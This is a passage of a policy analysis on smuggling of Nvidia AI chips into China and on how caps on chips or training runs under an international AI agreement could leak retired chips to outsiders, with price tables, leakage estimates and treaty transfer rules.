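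By June 2026 prices had changed, but new chips were still far more profitable. Eight used A100s cost between $22,000 and $76,000 outside China, depending on the source. Selling them in China for $83,000 would bring in $7,000 to $61,000, before the cost of the rest of the server, transport and bribes. A server with eight B300s, a newer Blackwell chip than the B200, cost about $400,000 in the United States and more than $1.1 million in China. That margin of $700,000 was at least eleven times as large, for a machine that takes up about as much room in a truck. The difference largely explains why the known cases involve new servers.

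Higher prices can mean that enforcement has cut supply or that demand has grown, and traders describe both. Several told the *Financial Times* that supplies had shrunk after the US stepped up its investigations at the end of 2025 and Taiwan and Malaysia tightened their checks, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *In China, Nvidia chips are selling at record prices*. Pan, Mo and Chen (2026), in *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at $1 million in China*, report the same fall in supply but also strong demand from Chinese technology companies. At the same time, Chinese customs officials were blocking legal H200s, and a memory shortage was raising the price of every kind of server.

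Comparing prices inside and outside China helps to separate these causes, because a worldwide boom or memory shortage should raise both. Rents for A100s on the world market rose by nearly 15% between January and May 2026, while the price of an A100 server in China roughly tripled. This compares rents with purchase prices, but the difference is large enough to suggest that most of the increase in China came from conditions there.

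B300 servers allow a cleaner comparison. The Chinese price in late 2025 comes from The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, the June prices from the *Financial Times*, and the October prices from Caijing magazine's *倒卖B300* (2026). The November prices come from the *Washington Post*, as reported in Shalev's *Banned Nvidia Chips Are Still on Sale in Shenzhen* (2026).

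| Date | Price quoted in China | Price in the United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan ($0.56 million) | About $0.4 million | 1.4 |
| June 2026 | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | About $0.4 million | 2.8 |
| October 2026 | Over 17 million yuan ($2.4 million) | About $0.55 million | 4.3 |
| November 2026 | $3.0–3.4 million | $0.5–0.6 million | 5–7 |

The first ratio is approximate because it applies the June US price back to late 2025. The trend is still clear, and the most recent weeks fit it. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that, after the US restricted Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres in mid-November, sellers outside China offered thousands of B300s that had been meant for those data centres. B300 rents in the United States fell by about 7% between October and late November, while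 rents in China rose by nearly 10% from the middle of November. If chips could enter China easily, the surplus elsewhere would have eased the shortage there.

These are asking prices, and some of the sellers have no hardware. Caijing followed a middleman who flew to Shenzhen in August to find B300s. On his third day, he went to a hotel where a server owner was supposedly staying and found forty or fifty other middlemen in the lobby and on the street. After two months, he had closed no deals. The 600,000 yuan price for an A100 server is the top of a range that traders gave to a newspaper.

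Enforcement has therefore probably made smuggling harder, but prices can't show how much smuggling has fallen. A wider price gap also makes smuggling more profitable, and a trader who makes a $2 million profit on one server can afford to lose several to customs. Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025, before most of the rise, and nobody has published a comparable count for 2026.

Scarcity of new chips has also made old ones more attractive. A Shenzhen reseller told the *South China Morning Post* that B300s had sold out there by early December and that buyers who wanted something immediately had to settle for H200s, H100s or even A100s (Fang, 2026, *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*). A crackdown on new servers can thus raise the price of retired ones. Huang told the Senate that American companies should be allowed to sell older generations abroad where the government permits it, a position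 Senator Katie Britt called "totally unacceptable".

### Russia and Iran

There is much less evidence for other restricted countries. Gamers Nexus notes that Nvidia products still reach Russia, although the company says it does not sell there. This claim covers graphics processors in general. In November 2026, a vendor named Cheng at Shenzhen's main electronics market told the *Washington Post* that Russians and Iranians had been buying from him for four or five years.

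If the seller was telling the truth, China is both a destination for chips and a place where they are resold on their way to other restricted countries. A chip could then fall under two or three sets of export rules before reaching its last owner. But this is one seller's claim, and it does not establish that any of the chips were used or that they reached either country.

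## Would a compute cap push more old chips out?

A count cap or a capacity cap would probably make owners retire more working chips, because each new chip would have to replace an old one. Today owners mostly add new chips to the old ones, as long as they have electricity for both. A training-run cap would let them keep doing that.

A cap on chips held would also shrink the domestic market for used chips. Kshirsagar's note for Princeton CITP describes how frontier buyers ordinarily pass their old chips to mid-tier buyers, who pass theirs to budget buyers. The cap applies to all of these buyers if they are in the capped state. A small cloud company could buy 1,000 used H100s only if it had room under its own limit or got rid of other chips first. Once most domestic owners have reached their limits, a seller can scrap its old chips or look for a buyer abroad.

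### Count caps

Under a count cap, an owner can get more computing power only by holding better chips. An owner limited to 1,000 chips, all of them A100s, could multiply its computing power by seven by replacing them with B200s. Replacing H100s with B200s would multiply it by 2.3. Each new Nvidia generation would give the owner a reason to replace its chips again.

Companies would get rid of their weakest chips first. Epoch AI estimates that Google received about 2.4 million TPU v5e chips between late 2022 and early 2025, each about a fifth as fast as an H100. Each would use up as much of Google's allowance as the fastest chip on the market. However, Google built them for its own data centres, so outsiders might struggle to use them.

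A count cap would also affect countries differently. Epoch AI found that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of their computing power because it relies on slower chips, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). If a treaty froze each country's number of chips, China could nearly double its share of computing power by switching to the chip models everyone else uses. US export rules currently prevent this. If an agreement relaxed them, China would have more reason than any other large owner to get rid of old chips.

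### Capacity caps

Under a capacity cap, each B200 forces out 2.3 H100s or seven A100s, so a delivery of new chips displaces more old ones than it would under a count cap. But the swap gives the owner no extra computing power, and its main benefit is lower running costs.

Those savings are small compared with the price of a new chip. An H100 draws 700 watts, while B200s draw about 440 watts for the same computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts the total draw of a data centre at roughly twice that of its chips, so replacing an H100 would save about 520 watts, or about $460 a year at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. Epoch AI's price for a B200 is $37,000, or roughly $16,000 for each H100 it replaces. The savings would take 35 years to cover that, or 11 years if the old chips were A100s.

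Replacing an old chip with a new one makes sense if the old chip sells for a good price. Marketplace prices for used H100s started at about $16,000 in the third quarter of 2026, so a sale could pay for the replacement chip, though not for the rest of the server. Under a capacity cap, owners would have much less reason to retire H100s if they couldn't sell them.

If the cap counted only operations, owners might have a commercial reason beyond lower bills to retire old chips, because they could get more work out of the same allowance with newer ones. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference, which means running models on long tasks with many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing power measured in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6 times. Capacity for this work therefore rose by about three-quarters for each unit of computing power. The gain came from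 better memory and faster links between chips, which such a cap wouldn't count.

### Training-run caps

A training-run cap doesn't force companies to give up chips, because they can still use them to run existing models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. If a cap had stopped training on half of the 4 million, companies would have had to find other uses for 2 million H100-equivalents, about as many as chipmakers were selling every seven weeks.

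Current demand could probably absorb that. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply. But a strict limit that lasted for years might weaken demand at home, because customers might buy less if models stopped improving. Chip rental prices would then fall, and owners would be more willing to sell their chips abroad.

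The monitoring rules that go with a training-run cap could have a more direct effect. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let a start-up keep two servers with eight H100s each in its own office, but a third would put it over the limit of 16. The start-up would then have to move its servers to a monitored facility, and some small owners would rather sell. The same draft includes export controls on AI chips, so they might not be able to sell abroad.

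### Adding a limit on new production

Some agreements might also limit the production of new chips. Such a limit would be easier to apply to AI chips than to most goods because so few companies make them. Owners would retire fewer chips, since fewer new ones would be available to replace them, but outsiders would pay more for each retired chip.

A capped state with 1,000,000 H100s that can get only 50,000 B200s a year would retire 50,000 H100s a year (5% of its stock) under a count cap and 115,000 (11.5%) under a capacity cap. If production stopped, neither cap would push out any chips, and chip failures would slowly take the state below its limit. An owner would then sell a working H100 only if a buyer abroad offered more than the chip could earn at home.

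Outsiders might well make such offers. The price of an A100 server in China roughly tripled in the months when new servers became harder to smuggle in. Outsiders also couldn't expect factories to make more of the older models. The Washington think tank IFP reports that Nvidia made about 250,000 H200s for Chinese customers by early March 2026, then paused production while it waited for import approvals and moved the capacity to Vera Rubin. A manufacturer with a fixed quota would have even less reason to use it on an old design, so used chips would be almost the only source of H100s.

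### An illustration with a million chips

A simple formula gives a sense of the quantities. It is an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose a capped state starts with C chips and retires a fixed share of that starting stock, s, every year. A share of the retired chips, p, reaches outsiders, and a share of the outsiders' chips, f, fails each year. Chips that have just arrived have not yet had time to fail. After t years, the outsiders hold

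p × s × C × (1 − (1 − f)^t) / f

working chips. Let C be 1,000,000 H100s, s 25% and f 9%, the upper failure rate from Meta's training run. If every retired chip leaks, 250,000 arrive in the first year. By the end of the second year, 227,500 of those still work and another 250,000 have arrived, which makes 477,500. The total is about 685,000 after three years and 873,000 after four, when the capped state has no H100s left. If only 5% of the retired chips leak, outsiders hold 43,600 after four years.

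| Share retired each year | 5% leak | 20% leak | 50% leak | All leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8,700 | 34,900 | 87,300 | 174,600 |
| 10% | 17,500 | 69,800 | 174,600 | 349,200 |
| 25% | 43,600 | 174,600 | 436,500 | 872,900 |

Only the product of the two shares matters, so halving the leak has the same effect as halving the rate of retirement. The failure rate matters much less. Lowering it from 9% to 6% raises the largest figure in the table only to about 914,000. The formula assumes that owners repair every chip that fails before retirement. If they repaired none, the largest figure would be nearer 700,000.

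If the capped state could get only 50,000 B200s a year and every retired chip leaked, outsiders would hold about 175,000 H100s after four years under a count cap and 402,000 under a capacity cap. The capacity cap leaks more when the supply of new chips limits how fast owners can replace old ones, but otherwise owners have a stronger reason to replace all their chips quickly under a count cap.

The type of cap also determines how strong the outsiders are compared with the capped state. Suppose that under either cap, 25% of the chips are retired each year, all the retired chips leak, and each replacement is 2.3 times as powerful as the chip it replaces. After four years, the capped state starts replacing its B200s with chips that are 2.3 times as powerful as the B200s. The figures in the next table are in H100-equivalents.

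| | Count cap | Capacity cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capped state after 4 years | 2,300,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Outsiders after 4 years | 873,000 (38%) | 873,000 (87%) |
| Capped state after 8 years | 5,290,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Outsiders after 8 years | 2,606,000 (49%) | 1,472,000 (147%) |

Under a capacity cap with full leakage, outsiders overtake the capped state in the fifth year. The capped state's computing power stays the same, while each year the outsiders receive a quarter of that amount and lose 9% of what they have. If this went on indefinitely, they would approach 2.8 times the capped state's computing power. With 5% leakage, they would never exceed 14% of it.

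Nobody knows what share would leak under a real cap. The closest comparison is smuggling into China, which Epoch AI put at about 3% of the world's computing power by the end of 2025, or between 1.5% and 8% at the ends of its range. Those chips left the supply chain despite licence rules, so 5% may be a fair guess for a ban that works about as well. That guess could be too low, because the known smuggling mostly involved a few large suppliers, while used chips pass through many small dealers.

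Without a ban, close to 100% of retired chips might go to actors outside the cap, because domestic buyers would be at their own limits. A few companies would largely decide how fast chips were retired. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

### Would new production make old chips irrelevant?

The most obvious objection is that the stock of old chips is tiny compared with current production. The next table adds up Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates for several major chips. The Nvidia figures cover January 2022 to October 2025, so they leave out the A100's first two years.

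| Chip | Number sold | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.9 million | 0.3 million |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 4.3 million | 4.3 million |
| Nvidia H20 | 1.5 million | 0.2 million |
| Nvidia B200 | 1.6 million | 4.0 million |
| Nvidia B300 | 0.9 million | 2.4 million |
| Google TPU v5e | 2.4 million | 0.5 million |
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C, 2024–25 | 1.3 million | 0.7 million |

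Epoch AI lists a 1,200-watt version of the B200 and counts it as about 2.5 H100s, slightly more than the 2.3 for the 1,000-watt version. Its table also doesn't subtract retired chips. This has little effect on the world total while sales are growing so fast, but it means the table doesn't show how many A100s are still in service.

By January 2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips had largely displaced the H100 and H200 in new sales, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

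The world probably now has around 50 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, and growth of 2.5 times a year would bring that to 47 million by early December 2026. The true figure may be higher. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three in* (Liang, 2026) reports that about 60 of the largest data centres had 12 million H100-equivalents in July, or 27% of the world's deployed total. That implies a total of 44 million in July, although some of those data centres were still under construction.

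All the A100s, H100s and H200s in the table come to 4.6 million H100-equivalents, about 9% of a 50-million total. Chipmakers sold about 3.9 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2025. If sales grew 2.5-fold over the following year, about six weeks of sales could now match the computing power of all those older chips. Josh You (2026) estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom, which makes Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in one quarter of 2026. That is seven times the computing power of all the A100s in the table.

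The objection is right as long as output keeps growing. If outsiders gained 873,000 H100s over four years while the world's total doubled every year, their gain would be about 0.1% of the total by the end. But a cap that worked would stop much of that growth. The United States received 78% of the world's new AI computing power in the first half of 2026, according to 何. If it accepted a cap and demand elsewhere did not make up the difference, chipmakers would lose most of their market. If the world's total then stayed at 50 million H100-equivalents, the same 873,000 chips would be 1.7% of it, and that share would not shrink over time.

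### Share or absolute number

Whether 1.7% is a lot depends on what the cap is for. If the capped states mainly want to stay ahead of everyone else, the relevant measure is the outsiders' computing power relative to their own. With 5% leakage, the outsiders in the illustration have about 2% of the capped state's computing power after four years under a count cap and 4% under a capacity cap, neither of which would threaten its lead.

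The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues addresses a different risk, that anyone at all might train a dangerously capable system. Its limits on unmonitored chips and on training runs are therefore absolute numbers, which don't depend on how many chips the monitored facilities hold. The 43,600 H100s that reach outsiders at 5% leakage are about 2,700 times what the draft would let anyone keep unmonitored, and linked together they could pass its training limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than a day. Scher and colleagues also point out that better algorithms and data let developers achieve more and more with the same amount of computation. A fixed number of leaked chips could therefore become more dangerous even as its share of the world total fell.

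The two standards can rank the caps differently. After eight years of full leakage, outsiders' computing power is much larger relative to the capped state's under the capacity cap, but larger in absolute terms under the count cap, because the chips they receive under that cap keep getting better.

The absolute standard also has a weakness, because outsiders already have chips. About 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If only those two countries accepted a cap, the rest of the world would start with about 18% of the total, or 9 million H100-equivalents, though American companies own some of that. A leak of 43,600 H100-equivalents would increase it by half a percent. Leaked chips would make much difference only if most other countries had also joined, leaving outsiders with few other chips. Scher and colleagues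 want nearly every state to join, so their concern applies more to their own treaty than to a deal between two countries.

### Could outsiders have bought new chips anyway?

A leaked chip adds to an outsider's computing power only if the outsider would not otherwise have bought a new one. If four out of five leaked chips replaced new ones, the 873,000 in the illustration would be a net gain of about 175,000. The actual share depends mostly on whether the countries that make AI chips are in the agreement and whether it restricts their exports.

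Very few countries could supply AI chips to an actor outside the cap. Epoch AI attributes over 60% of the world's AI computing power to Nvidia's chips and much of the rest to Google's and Amazon's, so American companies design the chips that provide most of it. Almost all advanced AI chips also pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step in which a factory joins the processor to its memory. China's Huawei is the main alternative, but Epoch AI (2026) found no evidence that it sells significant numbers abroad. Huawei's output for 2024 and 2025, about 700,000 H100-equivalents, was smaller than the 873,000 in the illustration.

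If the United States and Taiwan joined an agreement that barred sales of new AI chips to outsiders, used chips would become most outsiders' main source of computing power, and nearly every leaked chip would be a net gain for them. China would be an exception if it stayed outside, because it could use Huawei's chips. But Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. A few million used H100s would add a great deal to that.

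If the agreement instead limited what its members could hold but let their companies export freely, used chips would matter much less. At recent prices, a new B200 costs about as much per H100-equivalent as a used H100, so outsiders would buy used chips in large numbers only if the price fell. It might fall if capped owners were all selling at once. But the price of new chips would probably fall too, because Nvidia would have lost much of its home market and would have factory orders to fill and a strong incentive to seek customers in countries without a cap.

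## What could an outsider do with retired chips?

An outsider could use retired chips to train a new model or to run models that someone else has trained. Draft agreements mostly try to limit training, which is also much harder on old hardware.

### How long would training take?

The length of a training run depends on the amount of computation, the number of chips and how fast the chips actually work:

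time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved)

Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data or for each other. If they average 40% of their peak speed, a thousand A100s, each with a peak of 312 trillion operations per second, would need about 93 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, the limit on new training runs in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The 43,600 H100s that outsiders held after four years of 5% leakage in the earlier illustration would need about 67 days to perform 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times that limit.

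The next table applies the formula to some existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 and of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Epoch AI provides the other figures except the one for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which comes from a common rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token of training data. Nvidia lists V4-Pro as using 49 billion parameters for each token, and Quartz (2026) reports more than 32 trillion training tokens.

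| Model | Year | Training FLOP | Time on 1,000 A100s | Time on 43,600 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 2024 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 93 days | 16 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 4 × 10^24 | 1 year | 3 days |
| gpt-oss-120B | 2025 | 5 × 10^24 | 1.3 years | 3 days |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 9.4 × 10^24 | 2.4 years | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 16 years | 43 days |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 38 years | 101 days |
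| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 127 years | 11 months |

A thousand A100s could not match even the open models of 2025 in a reasonable time. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) puts the median notable model of 2025 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and 66 days of training, which would take about 5,800 A100s. The larger cluster could match every model in the table within four months except Grok 4, whose training run is the largest Epoch AI knows of.

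Several of these estimates are rough. Epoch AI inferred the figure for GPT-4.5 from the model's test scores. When Epoch AI tried this method on models with known training compute, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

### What would the electricity cost?

If a data centre draws twice as much power as its chips do, each A100 accounts for 0.8 kilowatts, and the 93-day run on 1,000 A100s would use about 1.8 million kilowatt-hours. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists industrial electricity at 5.6 cents a kilowatt-hour in China and 12 cents in the United States. At those prices, the electricity would cost between $100,000 and $210,000. About 140 B200s could do the same work in the same time for a third of the electricity cost.

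A cloud company that is short of power would retire the A100s more to free up power for new chips than to save on its electricity bill. In Nvidia's example, each kilowatt brings in nearly $50,000 of revenue a year. At that rate, new chips using the same 800 kilowatts would bring in about $10 million in those 93 days.

An outsider that can't buy new chips gives up none of that revenue. A state in that position may also be willing to run the chips at a loss, perhaps for military work or to avoid depending on foreign cloud companies. So a chip that is unprofitable in Virginia can still be worth having elsewhere. Power would be a more serious obstacle for the 43,600 H100s, which would need about 61 megawatts. At the same prices, the electricity for their 67-day run would cost between $5.5 million and $12 million.

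### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the model fits in the chips' memory. Training takes several times as much memory as running a model, because the chips also have to store the corrections they are making to each parameter. A common training setup needs about 16 bytes per parameter. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, according to vLLM's usage guide, *DeepSeek R1*. Training a model of that size would fill at least 135 A100s with 80 gigabytes each, or 671 V100s with 16 gigabytes each. A thousand A100s would have enough memory, but a few dozen would not, and more time would not make up for the shortage.

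The chips also need fast links to combine their results after every training step. Within a server, a V100 exchanges data at 300 gigabytes per second, an A100 at 600, an H100 at 900 and a B200 at 1,800. A slower network connects the servers to each other, and a buyer of used servers may have to buy the network switches and cables separately.

Breakdowns matter more in training than the chips' failure rate suggests. Cao and colleagues built a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s, ran it for a year and recorded 58 incidents that affected service. Fifty needed only a reset. The other eight were hardware failures, of which five were in ordinary processors, two in network cards and one in an AI chip. This is encouraging for buyers of old chips, although Cao and colleagues had stress-tested theirs and rejected the weak ones.

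At the same rate, a training run on 1,000 chips would have a little more than one incident a day. Each incident could stop the whole run and force it to restart from its last saved copy. Meta's new H100s had fewer than half as many disruptions per chip. Cao and colleagues kept 10% more chips than they needed. An outsider could also keep spares, take parts from dead machines, or pay repair shops like those in China.

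Software support also runs out. *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11* announced that newer builds of PyTorch, the software library most developers use to train models, would no longer work on the V100, about nine years after the chip came out. An older build still works on it. Nvidia is also dropping the V100 from its own programming tools. The A100 still works with all current PyTorch builds, but it would lose support around 2029 if it were dropped at the same age. Its owners could keep using old software, but they would have to adapt new models to it themselves.

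Similarly, models published in the newer 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats need converting before they will run on an A100.

The formula's 40% of peak speed depends on the operator's skill. *SHARE* (2026), which describes a project to build language models for the humanities, reports training a 4-billion-parameter model on eight A100s in 656 hours. By the six-operations rule, the chips ran at about 11% of peak speed if the reported 28 billion tokens cover both passes through the data, or 23% if they cover only one. At 20% of peak speed, the thousand A100s would need half a year to perform 10^24 FLOP.

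### Models trained on older or weaker chips

The best-known example is DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek launches 1.6 trillion parameter V4 on Huawei chips*. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which the same chips could do in 57 days at 40% of peak speed. So about 2,000 chips of the H100's generation were enough for one of the leading models of early 2025. About 6,500 A100s would match their combined speed.

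Other Chinese developers have used Huawei's Ascend chips, which are new but slow. Those sold in 2024 and 2025 had, on average, little more than half the computing power of an H100.

- *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025), by China Telecom and Huawei, describes training models of 105 billion to more than a trillion parameters entirely on Ascends. It reports that speed rose almost in proportion to the number of chips, up to thousands of them.
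- The developers of *Intern Lumina U2* (2026), which understands and generates images, trained it and run it entirely on Ascends. Memory per chip was their tightest limit.
- *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of DeepSeek's finished V4 models on a large Ascend system. Memory and communication between chips were among the main bottlenecks.

It is less clear which chips DeepSeek itself used for V4. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek trained the model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but Quartz says the split between Huawei and Nvidia chips is unknown and that Huawei claims only that its chips played a role.

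Intel has tried large-scale training on Aurora, an American supercomputer with Intel chips. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026), Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues increased the number of chip sections working on a 220-billion-parameter model from 384 to 12,288 and kept about 90% of the expected speed. But they trained the model on only 100 billion tokens, too few to make it competitive.

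These projects are strong evidence that slow chips can train large models, but they are less informative about retired chips. The Ascend and Aurora teams had large systems of matching chips, and in at least two cases the manufacturer's own engineers did some of the work. An outsider with used A100s bought in several lots would have a worse network and perhaps no help from the manufacturer, but it would have better software. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) finds that a popular program for running models supports only some of its features on Ascends.

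### Running models that already exist

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte. Two servers, each with eight 80-gigabyte A100s, have a total of 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough to hold one of these models. The draft treaty would let anyone keep both servers outside a monitored facility, because their combined speed is about 5 H100-equivalents and the limit is 16.

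BestHub's *INT8 Quantization and Inference Optimization of DeepSeek R1 Model* explains how to run R1 on two such servers. It uses versions of the model from the Chinese company Meituan that store the parameters as 8-bit whole numbers, which the A100 can process. These versions scored about as well as the original on two tests, and the A100s produced 33% to 50% more text than with 16-bit numbers. vLLM recommends eight H200s or four B200s for the same model.

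Cao and colleagues measured how many tokens per second different chips produced with Llama 3.1 70B, a mid-sized open-weight model from 2024.

| Test | 128 V100s | 8 A100s | 8 H100s | 8 B200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long prompts, short answers | 1,512 | 8,642 | 19,885 | 37,045 |
| Short prompts, long answers | 2,536 | 5,366 | 10,372 | 24,695 |
| Samples of real conversations | 3,520 | 3,402 | 5,265 | 41,857 |
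| *Combined peak speed (trillion operations per second)* | *16,000* | *2,496* | *7,912* | *18,000* |

The V100s have nearly the same peak speed as the B200s, but they produced only 4% to 10% as much text. The model is far too big for one V100, so it has to be split across a long chain of them. The A100s have 14% of the B200s' peak speed but produced over 20% as much text in the first two tests, even though the B200s ran newer software. Counting H100-equivalents therefore overstates how useful V100s are for models of this size and, if anything, undervalues A100s.

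The V100s cost about $60 each by March 2026, and the whole cluster about $22,000, compared with $600,000 for the eight B200s. Cao and colleagues calculate that the V100s produce 3.2 times as many tokens per dollar of hardware in the first test, but they compare bare V100s with a complete B200 system. Including the rest of the V100 cluster reduces the advantage to about 10%.

Electricity for the V100s cost $0.20 per million tokens at American prices, when a commercial provider was charging $0.88. The $0.20 figure may be too low, because it implies that each V100 draws about 70 watts, and the chip can draw 300.

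Smaller models suit old chips better. *BIRDS* (2026), which compared three types of Nvidia chip, concludes that older ones remain effective for models that fit on a single chip. But an outsider hardly needs retired data-centre chips to run small models. Epoch AI found in 2025 that one high-end gaming card could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier, though the gap may be wider in real use than on tests.

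Retired chips could also run large numbers of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. In the second test, eight A100s produced enough text for about 100 agents writing 50 tokens a second each. A thousand A100s could run about 13,000 agents, or fewer if the agents had to keep long documents in memory. Each eight-chip server uses about 6 kilowatts and can work alone, so the 125 servers could be in 125 separate buildings. Old chips scattered among many owners could therefore run agents well, though they would be nearly useless for an ordinary training run. Developers are also working on training methods that need less communication between sites, which Barnett expects to make small, scattered clusters more dangerous.

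An outsider might not need to train its own models. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of 2026 were on average four months behind the best closed ones. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two recent open-weight models, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. As long as companies keep releasing such models, most buyers of retired chips would probably get more out of running them than training worse ones.

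### Better methods make old chips more useful

Because algorithms and training data keep improving, a fixed stock of chips can train better models each year, even as some chips fail.

Estimates of how fast training efficiency improves vary widely. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026) uses a recent estimate that it doubles every 4.5 months, or grows about sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates twentyfold, with an interval of 2 to 200. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a low estimate of 1.6-fold, but it holds data and model size fixed and so leaves out much of what an outsider would gain.

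If training efficiency improves tenfold a year, the thousand A100s could, at the end of 2027, train a model in 93 days that would take 10^25 FLOP today, slightly more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A year later, the same run could match a model that would take 10^26 FLOP today. If efficiency only doubles each year, the run would reach the equivalent of 4 × 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2028, about the level of R1.

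Running models also gets cheaper. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that, for open-weight models, better methods cut the cost of reaching a given test score to about a third each year. At that rate, the same retired servers could run about three times as many equally capable agents after a year.

Small clusters may gain less from algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the main advances of the past decade helped large training runs far more than small ones. Over ten years, the gain may have been only about twentyfold at 10^16 FLOP, compared with more than 20,000-fold at 10^23. This matters more for a university department than for a state with a thousand A100s, whose runs would be in the range where the gains were large. The result is uncertain for runs that large, because the experiments behind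 it stopped at 10^18 FLOP.

A bigger limit is that some of the gain comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. Someone has to train the larger model first. In one early case described by Epoch AI, the small model kept 97% of the larger one's ability with 3% of the training compute.

### Would the frontier leave old chips behind?

For now, the most advanced developers are getting further ahead of anyone with a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that training computation for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, so the 43,600 in the illustration would equal about 3% of its capacity. Meta plans a site more than twice as large by January 2028. Better methods do not close this gap, since the leading companies use them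 too and often invent them. On this view, outsiders with old chips would always face opponents with much better AI.

A training-run cap would undo most of that argument. If new models in capped states had to be trained with less than 10^24 FLOP, a thousand A100s could match the largest permitted run in about three months. The 43,600 H100s could do a hundred times as much computation in less time. Models trained on these chips would still have to compete with models trained before the cap, but in 43 days the H100s could do as much computation as went into GPT-4.5.

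A capacity cap would change less, because it would stop a state's lead over outsiders from growing but would not remove it. A state that kept a million H100s could still use them all for one training run, and it would have 23 times as much computing power as the outsiders.

Either cap could also slow outsiders down by giving them less to copy. If the capped states stopped training larger models, or stopped publishing their parameters, distillation could bring outsiders up to the level of existing models but not much beyond it. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Barnett thinks any halt longer than a few months needs some such restriction, but that it would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves. Outsiders could then run those systems on their old chips, and the discoveries would let them train more efficiently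 on the same chips.

Efficiency gains could eventually make even very small clusters matter. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP. If training efficiency rose tenfold each year, then after two years the same chips could train an equally capable model in 18 days. That run would use only 10^22 FLOP, the level below which the draft treaty requires neither approval nor monitoring.

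## How could an agreement keep retired chips from leaving?

The simplest provision would ban capped states from transferring chips to outsiders, as the naval treaties did for warships. But nobody keeps a full record of where used chips go, so an agreement also needs a way to establish which chips exist, who holds them, and whether those removed from the count can no longer be used.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed rules for preventing leakage of retired chips. It caps training runs, but its rules on transfer and disposal would also work under a cap on chips.

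### One server under the MIRI draft

Suppose an American cloud company has a server with eight A100s in a large, monitored data centre in Virginia. The server appears in a register that the US government submits to the treaty's technical body and updates at least every 90 days. The company installs a newer server and puts the old one in a storeroom. The old server stays on the register because, under Article V, surplus and broken chips count as working chips until the technical body certifies their destruction.

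The company then finds a buyer, a university in Brazil, and Brazil has joined the treaty. The technical body must receive at least 14 days' notice and approve the transfer before the server moves. Article VI makes approval the default for transfers between parties. The two governments agree on the route, custody and receipt with the technical body, and inspectors may watch. If the best offer came from a country outside the treaty, refusal would be the default. The same rules apply to gifts, and presumably to a shipment to the company's own subsidiary.

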